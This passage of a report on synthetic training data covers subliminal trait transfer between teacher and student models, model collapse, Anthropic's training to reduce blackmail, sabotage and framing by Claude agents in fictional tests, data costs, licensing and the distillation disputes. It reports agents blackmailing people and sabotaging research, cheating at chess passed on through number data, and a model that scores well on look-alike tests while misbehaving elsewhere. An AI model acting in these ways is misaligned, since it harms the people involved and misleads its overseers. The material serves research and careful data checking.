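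In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether number frequencies alone could transmit a biased teacher's trait. They counted how often the teacher began its answers with each number, then built artificial sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The artificial sequences kept 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. A slight preference for certain numbers can therefore carry much of the trait in some models, while in others the transfer depends more on other patterns in the teacher's answers.

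### Why a shared base model matters

The original study found that the owl preference did not pass between different base models, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The study explained this with a mathematical argument, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) develops further.

Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and acquiring the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. The teacher's output for some unrelated prompt then changes by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ describes how strongly each output depends on each weight. If the student takes one small training step to match that output, its weights move by $\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta_T$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Multiplying the two changes gives

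$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about.

For example, suppose a teacher and student start from the same model with two weights, and fine-tuning the teacher to prefer owls raises its first weight by 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged. One of the model's outputs for a number prompt rises by 2 for each unit of the first weight and by 1 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's output is 0.2 higher than the student's. One training step toward the teacher's output, with a step size of 0.1, raises the student's weights by 0.04 and 0.02. The student's first weight has then moved 40% of the way to the teacher's value, which gives the student some of the preference for owls. If the student had a different base model, its number output might depend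 on weights unrelated to owls.

The argument covers a single small training step and doesn't show how large the effect will be after thousands of steps on sampled text. A toy experiment with handwritten digits does support it. The teacher network learned to recognise digits. The student saw only images of random noise and learned to match some of the teacher's other outputs, which had no assigned meaning. The student then recognised digits much better than chance, provided the two networks had started with the same weights.

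Tang and colleagues found that a shared base model greatly strengthens the effect in language models but isn't necessary for it. They trained thousands of small students on number sequences and compared each with control students, whose teachers had no animal preference. The table shows how many students gave their teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median rise among them.

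| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

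### A fragile effect, or a hidden one?

Later attempts to reproduce subliminal learning gave mixed results. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) tested the prompt-based method on four models and reports a meaningful effect in only one, and none for a belief as long as "AI is superior to humans".

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed subliminal learning to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a training method that freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. The number of added weights depends on a setting called the rank. The effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

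*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in that comparison. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. With the rate tuned separately for each rank, the lowest ranks showed the strongest effect. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with rank 1 named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 sequences, the student with all its weights trained also acquired a strong preference. LoRA makes the effect easier to produce, but developers can't rule it out by avoiding LoRA, especially since SFT sets are now often larger than 500,000 examples.

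Researchers also disagree about what the student learns. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the owl prompt has roughly the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the model's internal activations. The student learns a similar vector. For four animals, adding the vector to the model did not make it name the animal, and students did not pick up those preferences either.

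But Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (*Beyond Owls*, 2026) report that skills can also pass from teacher to student, and that a single steering vector doesn't fully reproduce them. They trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer ordinary Alpaca instructions, and removed anything about counting letters or spelling. Training on the remaining 11,000 answers raised a student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the best steering vector reached 48.8%. In a weaker version of the experiment, the student reached 44.1%, and a control student trained on the unmodified model's answers stayed at 26.6%. A student from a different model family, Nemotron, gained almost nothing.

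The same researchers trained students on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. This experiment used the teacher's token probabilities, which carry more information than the text alone. The researchers don't know how often anything similar happens in commercial training, where the data is more varied.

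Ordinary prose can also pass a teacher model's preferences to a student model. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals. Students of a teacher with a preference for dolphins named the dolphin 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. For the owl, the difference was 3.6 points, which could be chance.

A related effect, phantom transfer, does cross between model families. The teacher model has a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, and answers ordinary instructions. A filter then removes every answer that refers to the preference. Feng and colleagues note that the remaining answers still contain subtle traces of it, which people and language models can often identify. Phantom transfer may therefore happen mostly because the filter misses these traces, whereas the number experiments show that a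 trait can pass even when a reader would find nothing to filter.

### Training on generated text again and again

When each student model teaches the next, inherited traits can fade or build up. Vo and colleagues tracked a preference for owls through three chains of ten students. Each student was a fresh copy of the same Qwen model, trained on numbers generated by its predecessor. The first students mentioned owls in 55.6% of their answers about animals, and the tenth students in 21.1%. The original model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers. Vo and colleagues had picked two of the three teachers because many of those teachers' answers passed the number filter, so the preference might fade faster in other chains.

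A more common worry is model collapse, in which repeated training on generated text makes a model's output narrower and less accurate. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that when each generation of models learns from the previous one's output, rare patterns disappear first and errors reinforce each other. In response, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) argues that the damage depends on discarding the real data, and that keeping it alongside the generated text prevents collapse.

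Suppose a set of 1,000 answers includes one poem in dialect, and a model trained on the set reproduces its proportions exactly. When the model writes 1,000 new answers, the chance that none is a dialect poem is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If each new batch replaces the previous one as training data, later models cannot learn to write dialect poems from it once they have vanished, and the chance that they have vanished after ten generations is about 84%. If the developer instead adds each batch to the original 1,000 answers, the poem remains in the set. Real models often favour common answers over rare ones, which would speed up the loss under replacement.

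Ordinary SFT is closer to the case where the real data stays. Each student usually starts from a base model trained on an enormous amount of human text, and a separate teacher model generates the answers. Lambert associates collapse mostly with repeated training on a model's own unfiltered, repetitive output. Human data, several different teachers, duplicate removal and strong filters largely prevent it. Li and colleagues' theory of verifiers is consistent with this, since a fixed teacher or verifier keeps adding information the student lacks.

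The match isn't exact, because in SFT the human text is retained mainly in the base model's weights. The SFT set may contain very little human text, as with NVIDIA's Nemotron-4. A developer who repeatedly used each round's student as the next round's teacher, with no fresh prompts, new teachers or outside checks, would be much closer to the replacement case.

A single round of training on generated data can also reduce variety, though far less than collapse does. A student that copies its teacher's usual layout, as the 2023 imitation models copied ChatGPT's lists, uses other layouts less often. Rejection sampling can narrow the data further because it keeps few answers to the hardest problems. Human text seems to counteract some of this, since students did slightly better when trained on a chatbot's rewrites of varied web pages than on answers it wrote from scratch.

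### Passing on values deliberately

Developers also use generated data to teach a model how to behave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to correct a failure in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, a model working as an agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions 22% of the time.

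Training on about 10,000 similar stories, or 30 million tokens, in which Claude resisted the temptation lowered the rate only to 15%. The researchers then used system prompts to get answers that discussed the ethics of the situation, and trained on those answers without the prompts. This lowered the rate to about 3%, and a set of 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

Another dataset achieved the same 1% with only 3 million tokens. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so Claude is never tempted itself and uses no tools. The two approaches differed most on separate automated audits of the model's behavior, where training on the look-alike stories hardly helped and the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Look-alike training can therefore hide a problem by improving the score on the test that would have revealed it.

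The effect of the advice data depended heavily on a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the data and was also the model being corrected, so a model given clear written guidance can produce training data that teaches better behavior than its own.

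The researchers think the advice worked because it taught reasons as well as actions, but they say they don't fully understand their results. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution together with stories about admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. These texts resembled pretraining data, and models learned facts about the constitution better from them than from the same content rewritten as questions and answers.

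Anthropic tested only its own models on a limited set of scenarios, so other developers may get different results. But its released models fit the pattern of the experiments. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on stories resembling the tests and almost never used blackmail in them. In situations very different from those stories, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them.

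### Checking the teacher and the finished set

Before generating data, a developer should check whether the teacher and student share a base model. If they do, even careful filtering may not keep an unwanted trait from passing to the student. Using a teacher from another model family lowers this risk considerably, though students often learn better from a teacher in their own family.

The developer should also run the tests planned for the student on the teacher, including questions about its identity, harmless requests it might refuse, and audits of its conduct. Repeating the tests with different system prompts helps because the results can depend on the prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%.

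Developers can first check the finished set by counting names of other models, refusals of harmless requests, and the most common opening phrases. Comparing several answers to the same prompt shows how much variety is left. Some hidden preferences also show up in text embeddings, the lists of numbers that developers use to cluster prompts. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes using simple embeddings to find the topic of a bias that had survived filtering.

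The most direct check for inherited traits is to train two trial students, one on the finished set and one on a trusted model's answers to the same prompts. Both should use the training settings planned for the real run, because the same data gave Feng and colleagues a rate of 3% with one method and 87% with another. The test questions should include everyday requests as well as direct questions about the trait, because many of their students named "Qwen" as their favourite animal but mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to unrelated questions. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's, so a test for one exact trait can miss a similar one.

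A developer needs about 770 independent answers from each student to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise as small as 1% to 3%. If the developer has no particular trait in mind, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) instead offers a method that identifies acquired traits from the weights that LoRA added, without needing the training data.

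## Choosing among the sources: money, results and permission

A developer planning a dataset has to compare the four sources on price and results, and check who has given permission to use them. The prices below are the estimates given earlier, and the speeds are rough.

| Source | Price per example | Coverage | Quality | Speed | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid writers | About $3.50 for an InstructGPT demonstration; often hundreds of dollars for an expert task in 2026 | Whatever the developer orders | Depends on hiring and review; some writers paste in chatbot answers | Weeks to months | Clear, if the contract covers training |
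| Volunteers and employees | No wages for volunteers; about $13 of staff time for Dolly | What contributors know and enjoy | Uneven, and a few people may write most of it | Two months to a year | Clear, because contributors agree beforehand |
| The internet | Computing only | Many subjects, but few refusals or assistant-like replies | Mixed; needs filtering and often rewriting | Days to weeks | Often unclear |
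| A stronger model | 0.1 to 5 cents; $0.70 to $14 for an agent session | Whatever the prompts ask for | Often better than paid writing, but with the teacher's faults | Hours to days | Depends on the teacher's terms |

### The same budget for people and models

Most experiments that compare human and synthetic data use equal numbers of examples, which hides the difference in price. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues instead spent the same amount on each. They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5) on two tasks, answering requests helpfully and summarising Reddit posts. Two of them had earlier studied, in *Distill or Annotate?* (2023), whether to spend a fixed budget on more human labels or on distilling a larger model.

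Each example had a conversation and two candidate answers, one marked as better. For the synthetic examples, an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 wrote a conversation based on a random persona, then two answers to the last message. Qwen3 32B compared the answers 32 times in random order, and the majority vote decided which was better. The human examples came from public datasets of people's preferences. With both kinds, the researchers first ran SFT on the preferred answers, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

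The researchers priced a human example at $1.30, based on an Anthropic project that paid crowd workers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 conversations. A synthetic example cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summarization, nearly all of it for judging. Writing the helpfulness conversations cost $15.56 in total, while judging them cost $1,052.67. A developer who wanted demonstrations without comparisons could therefore pay far less than a cent for each one.

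An open OpenAI model scored the results by comparing each trained model's answers with reference answers to 2,048 test prompts. Most of the gains from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, after which they levelled off. More data eventually made Olmo worse. At $1,000, its helpfulness win rate had dropped from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence had risen from 5.5% to 17.5%. Counting broken-off answers is almost free, so it is a useful early warning, though a steady count doesn't prove that more training is safe.

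Human data improved the models much less per dollar than synthetic data did. $100 bought 76 human examples or about 9,800 synthetic ones. With budgets up to $1,000, models trained on HelpSteer3, the best human helpfulness set, stayed close to their starting performance, and no human set beat the synthetic data at the same price. At $13,000, enough for 10,000 human examples, HelpSteer3 beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

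About $100 buys roughly 10,000 synthetic helpfulness examples. For the same number of examples, the human data was at least as useful as the synthetic data for two of the three models, but it cost about 130 times as much.

On summarization, human data never caught up. With Llama, the best win rate was 59% for human data and 72% for synthetic data. Qwen could already summarise fairly well before any training, and a small amount of human data made it worse:

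| Human examples | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

A developer who bought 500 human examples for a skill the model already had could therefore end up with a worse model and wrongly conclude that the examples were bad.

Banerjee and colleagues also tried mixing the two sources, spending 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data. Even with 95% of the budget spent on human data, the mixture had nearly seven synthetic helpfulness examples for each human one. No mixture had a higher average win rate than the better source alone, and several did worse than either source alone. For Llama's summaries, every mixture scored between 52% and 56%.

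The researchers advise choosing one source, but they tested only mixtures of two datasets for the same task. Mixing sources that supply different things can help, as it did for Meta's Humpback. People could also write examples specifically for requests that the synthetic data handles badly, an untested idea that the researchers suggest for future work.

Human data also varied in quality. Training on SHP, a dataset of preferences inferred from Reddit comment scores, made every model worse. Reddit users vote for jokes and for comments they happen to see, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's answers. Removing low-scoring comments and off-topic forums didn't solve the problem. Anthropic's human data did worse than HelpSteer3 even though the test prompts came from the same collection as Anthropic's data, so data that closely matches the test isn't necessarily better.

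The study has some limits as evidence about demonstrations. The HelpSteer3 annotators compared assistants' answers instead of writing their own, so the experiment mostly measures the value of human judgment, not human writing. The $1.30 price is for crowd work. Varying it between $1.00 and $1.60 changed little, but at $100 an example, a realistic price for expert work, the 10,000 examples would have cost $1 million.

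All the synthetic data came from one small model, and a stronger teacher model might have raised the level at which the gains stopped. The model judge is less of a concern, because on 50 helpfulness comparisons it agreed with two of the researchers 72% and 76% of the time, close to the 80% rate at which they agreed with each other.

### Demonstrations or comparisons

People can also judge answers instead of writing them, which produces comparison data. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) used more than 1,000 training runs to find out how to divide a budget between demonstrations and comparison data. The models had fewer than 10 billion parameters and were trained on 100 to 20,000 examples. The tasks were helpfulness, summarization, following precise instructions and school mathematics.

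Using only demonstrations worked best with fewer than 1,000 examples, but with more, it was better to shift towards comparisons. On three of the four tasks, 1,250 demonstrations with 3,750 comparisons did about as well as a set four times as large, made up of 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons.

Training without demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The base model often answered with a bare number, and even after training on 10,000 comparisons, it didn't set out its steps in the required format. Using less than 10% of the budget for demonstrations fixed most of these problems and improved results on mathematical tests by 15% to 20%.

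These results assume that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same. When Raghavendra and colleagues generated mathematics data with GPT-4o, a demonstration cost 0.23 cents and a comparison 0.11 cents. They cite crowd-worker prices of $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison. The gap is probably wider for experts, who might need 45 minutes to write an answer but only ten to choose between two. The researchers simulated several price ratios and found that most of a large budget was still better spent on comparisons unless demonstrations were much cheaper.

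Demonstrations are still worth the higher price for tasks at which the model nearly always fails. If both of the model's answers to a tax question are wrong, an accountant who picks the better one hasn't shown the model a correct answer. The two budget studies also share two researchers and much of their method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

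### Languages with little data

Human examples seem to keep their advantage longer in languages that appear less often in training data. Pecher, Cegin and colleagues tested this in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026), using 11 languages, including Welsh, Telugu, Azerbaijani and Swahili. The main tasks were classifying texts by sentiment, topic or user intention. The researchers gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model ten human examples for each task and language, then used it to generate 200 examples for each label.

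The researchers trained XLM-RoBERTa, a small multilingual model, on either the synthetic texts or human-labelled ones. Up to about 100 examples, the source made little difference. After that, results with human data kept rising while those with synthetic data began to level off. At 400 examples, the gap was up to 10 percentage points in the languages with little or moderate data, and up to 5 in English and German. Models trained on synthetic data also did worse than chance more often.

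Part of this gap may come from the texts themselves rather than from who chose the labels. The human-labelled examples were real texts from the same collections as the test, while the model generated its own. Pecher and colleagues also did not try to make the generated texts more varied, and they suggest that more variety might narrow the gap. Classifying a Welsh product review is much easier than writing a good answer in Welsh, so synthetic data could stop helping at a quite different point for an assistant.

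Even so, synthetic data was very useful at the start. Small models trained on as few as 50 generated examples classified texts better, on average, than the large model that wrote the examples. A developer with no Welsh data could reasonably start with generated examples and then pay Welsh speakers to add real ones.

### Dividing $50,000

Suppose a team spends $50,000 on expert demonstrations. At Mercor's average of $111 an hour, a 45-minute demonstration costs $83.25, and adding 20% for review brings it to $99.90, so the team gets about 500 demonstrations. If it uses a broker that charges $150 for the same hour, it gets about 370.

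At 1.02 cents each, the same budget buys 4.9 million synthetic examples. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, the gains levelled off before spending reached $1,000, or about 98,000 examples, so nearly all of the budget would go to examples past that point. Large sets can still be worthwhile if they keep adding something new, as the OpenThoughts set did.

Neither extreme looks sensible. The table shows how the team might divide the money for a general assistant, and for a specialist one that helps lawyers with tenancy disputes in one country. The quantities and all the prices except the expert rates are assumptions.

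| Item | Assumed price | General assistant | Specialist assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated demonstrations from a strong teacher | $0.05 | 150,000 for $7,500 | 50,000 for $2,500 |
| Comparisons judged by a model | $0.02 | 50,000 for $1,000 | 25,000 for $500 |
| Demonstrations by ordinary writers | $5 | 2,000 for $10,000 | – |
| Expert demonstrations | $100 | 50 for $5,000 | 200 for $20,000 |
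| Writing tests and reading samples | $50 an hour (general), $111 (specialist) | 300 hours for $15,000 | 150 hours for $16,650 |
| Reserve | – | $11,500 | $10,350 |
| Total | | $50,000 | $50,000 |

For the general assistant, a model writes nearly all the examples, because current teacher models answer most everyday requests well. The ordinary writers work on known gaps, such as editing requests with several constraints or languages that the teacher model writes badly. The largest expense is paying people for testing and checking, since generating more examples won't reveal what is wrong with them.

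The specialist team should spend money on the test first. If a lawyer takes 45 minutes to write a question with a reliable answer, 100 hours produce about 133 questions, enough to measure accuracy to within roughly 9 percentage points. The team then has the teacher answer them. If the teacher gets 95% right, buying 200 expert demonstrations of the same kind of question would be a poor use of money, and the lawyers should look for harder cases. If it gets 60% right, the generated answers need much stricter checking, and expert demonstrations are worth more.

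In the remaining 50 hours, a lawyer can read 300 generated answers at ten minutes each. If none is faulty, the true error rate is probably below 1%.

Two hundred expert demonstrations are 0.4% of the specialist set, so they may have little effect if the team just adds them to the rest. The team could show a few of them to the teacher each time it generates an example, which would let the lawyers' way of working influence all 50,000 examples. The team could also repeat each demonstration ten times in the training data, raising their share to about 4%, and check that the model doesn't just memorise them.

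### Consent, licences and pay

A low price doesn't help a developer who has no right to use the data. Permission is simplest when people agree beforehand to share what they write, as OpenAssistant's volunteers and WildChat's users did. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, point out that agreeing to produce new text differs from being asked about text that already exists. Someone who answered a question on a forum in 2012 would not have expected the answer to be used to train a chatbot.

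A user's consent also doesn't cover everybody mentioned in a conversation. If a WildChat user pasted in a colleague's email, the colleague didn't consent. Developers who reuse logs should therefore remove personal details even when the user has consented.

Forum text involves at least two more parties, the site and the authors. SHP has no formal licence. According to Banerjee and colleagues, its creators say that they collected it under Reddit's terms for automated access and that users own what they wrote. Reddit and some publishers have since sold licences to AI developers, but Kandpal and Raffel note that most authors whose text is used for training still receive nothing.

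The licence label on a dataset isn't always reliable. Banerjee et al. and *Balancing the Budget* both use a public set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The two papers link to the same page, but one lists the licence as MIT and the other as CC BY 4.0. Both licences allow commercial use, but their conditions differ, and neither label shows that the people who wrote the posts gave permission.

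Restrictions can also apply to synthetic data. A model wrote all of Banerjee and colleagues' conversations, but they started with personas from a collection whose licence forbids commercial use. They plan to release the generated data under the same licence, which would be an obstacle for a company that wanted to sell a model trained on it.

Paying authors would be a more direct solution. Kandpal and Raffel estimated the cost of having people write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. They assumed a speed of 30 words a minute and a wage of $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. Even then, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as training the model. The cost exceeded 10% of annual revenue for eight of the ten developers whose revenue they considered.

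These figures mostly concern pretraining. By the same method, the text in LIMA, about 560,000 words, would cost $1,200. That is certainly too low, because the method allows no time for thinking. Its estimate for InstructGPT's responses is about $1,000, a fiftieth of the earlier estimate for writing those demonstrations. But even at 50 times that rate, LIMA would cost $60,000, which many companies could afford. Finding the authors may be harder than paying them, because few web pages record who wrote them in a form software can read, let alone how to pay that person.

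### Terms of use

The main restriction on generated data is usually the teacher model's terms of use. Companies that sell access to a model commonly forbid customers to train competing models on its output, which is why Databricks had its employees write Dolly's training data.

Distillation is ordinary practice, and the disputes over it are about permission. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) gave the example of Google, which distils its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and added that academics often distil commercial models for research.

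The terms bind whoever opened the account, but it is much less clear whether they bind someone who downloads a published dataset of that account's conversations. A developer can avoid the question by using its own model as the teacher, or an open one whose licence permits this kind of training. Qwen3 32B, the judge in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while Llama models come with Meta's own conditions. Recording the source, licence and teacher for every example also helps, because the developer can then remove the affected examples if a problem comes up.

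### The distillation disputes of 2025 and 2026

These terms became an international issue with DeepSeek's R1 model. According to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024. When R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI said DeepSeek might have used its data without permission, and the White House official David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI repeated the accusation in a February 2026 memo to a US House committee. Mahmood described the memo in testimony there. In it, OpenAI accused Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to extract American models' abilities.

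Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. In June it sent two US senators a letter about Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, added larger numbers:

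| Period | Accused company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Up to February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | over 16 million |
| April 22 to June 5 | Alibaba | over 28.8 million |
| May to July | Alibaba | over 151 million |
| May to July | Moonshot | over 23 million |
| 14 days in July | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million |

If the average answer had 500 tokens, which is a guess, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 75 billion tokens, slightly more than the first SFT stage of Nemotron 3 Ultra. According to the September report, Alibaba converted Claude's reasoning into SFT data for several Qwen models.

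The same report also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude, showing the customers Claude's answers and saving the exchanges for training. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days, and some of the forwarded material included passwords and confidential company data. If this is right, those customers supplied training prompts without knowing it, and a third company also received their data.

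Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports that Anthropic also accused SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, of training on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. A developer who buys conversations should therefore ask how the seller got them.

The request volumes are probably the most reliable part of the evidence, because Anthropic can count requests on its own servers and see which accounts behaved alike. Linking those accounts to a particular company is harder, and although Anthropic expresses high confidence, outsiders can't examine the traffic. The counts also don't show how much any model improved. Some of the requests were customers' ordinary questions, and Alibaba allegedly also used Claude for engineering work. Anthropic says its own research found that fewer exchanges can produce large gains, which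 makes a substantial effect believable but doesn't measure it in Qwen or Kimi.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses of distillation. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that music publishers are also suing Anthropic for training Claude on lyrics without a licence, with one claim seeking more than $3 billion. Anthropic's defence is fair use, an exception in US copyright law. The distillation cases raise different legal questions, about terms of service and alleged fraud, but in both disputes the owner of some text objects to its use in training a model.

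VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot told Chinese media its Kimi K3 model had improved because of changes to its architecture, and denied that the gains came from distillation. OpenAI says it stopped an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from its models and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote about the June letter for the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment at the time. They quote Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation is standard throughout the industry. Anthropic agrees that the method is legitimate, so his defense of distillation doesn't address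 the claims about fake accounts.

The US government has mostly issued warnings. In April 2026 a White House memo accused entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The proposed responses included sharing intelligence with AI companies and finding ways to hold foreign entities accountable, RTTNews reported in *Concerns raised over AI model theft campaigns linked to China*. China's embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

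In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint advisory that six companies had extracted billions of tokens from US models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu).

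The US has not imposed sanctions over distillation. It nearly put DeepSeek on the Entity List, its export blacklist, but held back to avoid raising tensions before a meeting between the two countries' presidents, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). As the title indicates, the grounds were military and intelligence ties. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had listed no Chinese developer of open models over distillation and had issued no comprehensive policy on it.

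In the meantime, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation that breaks their terms. Anthropic also introduced new technical defences in October.

A US rule that took effect on November 19 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, which limits the computing power available to the same developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told VOA that blocking distillation is likely to hurt some Chinese laboratories sooner than limits on computing power would, because they need other models' output for the training that follows pretraining. Limits on computing power would greatly affect the large pretraining runs for their next flagship models.
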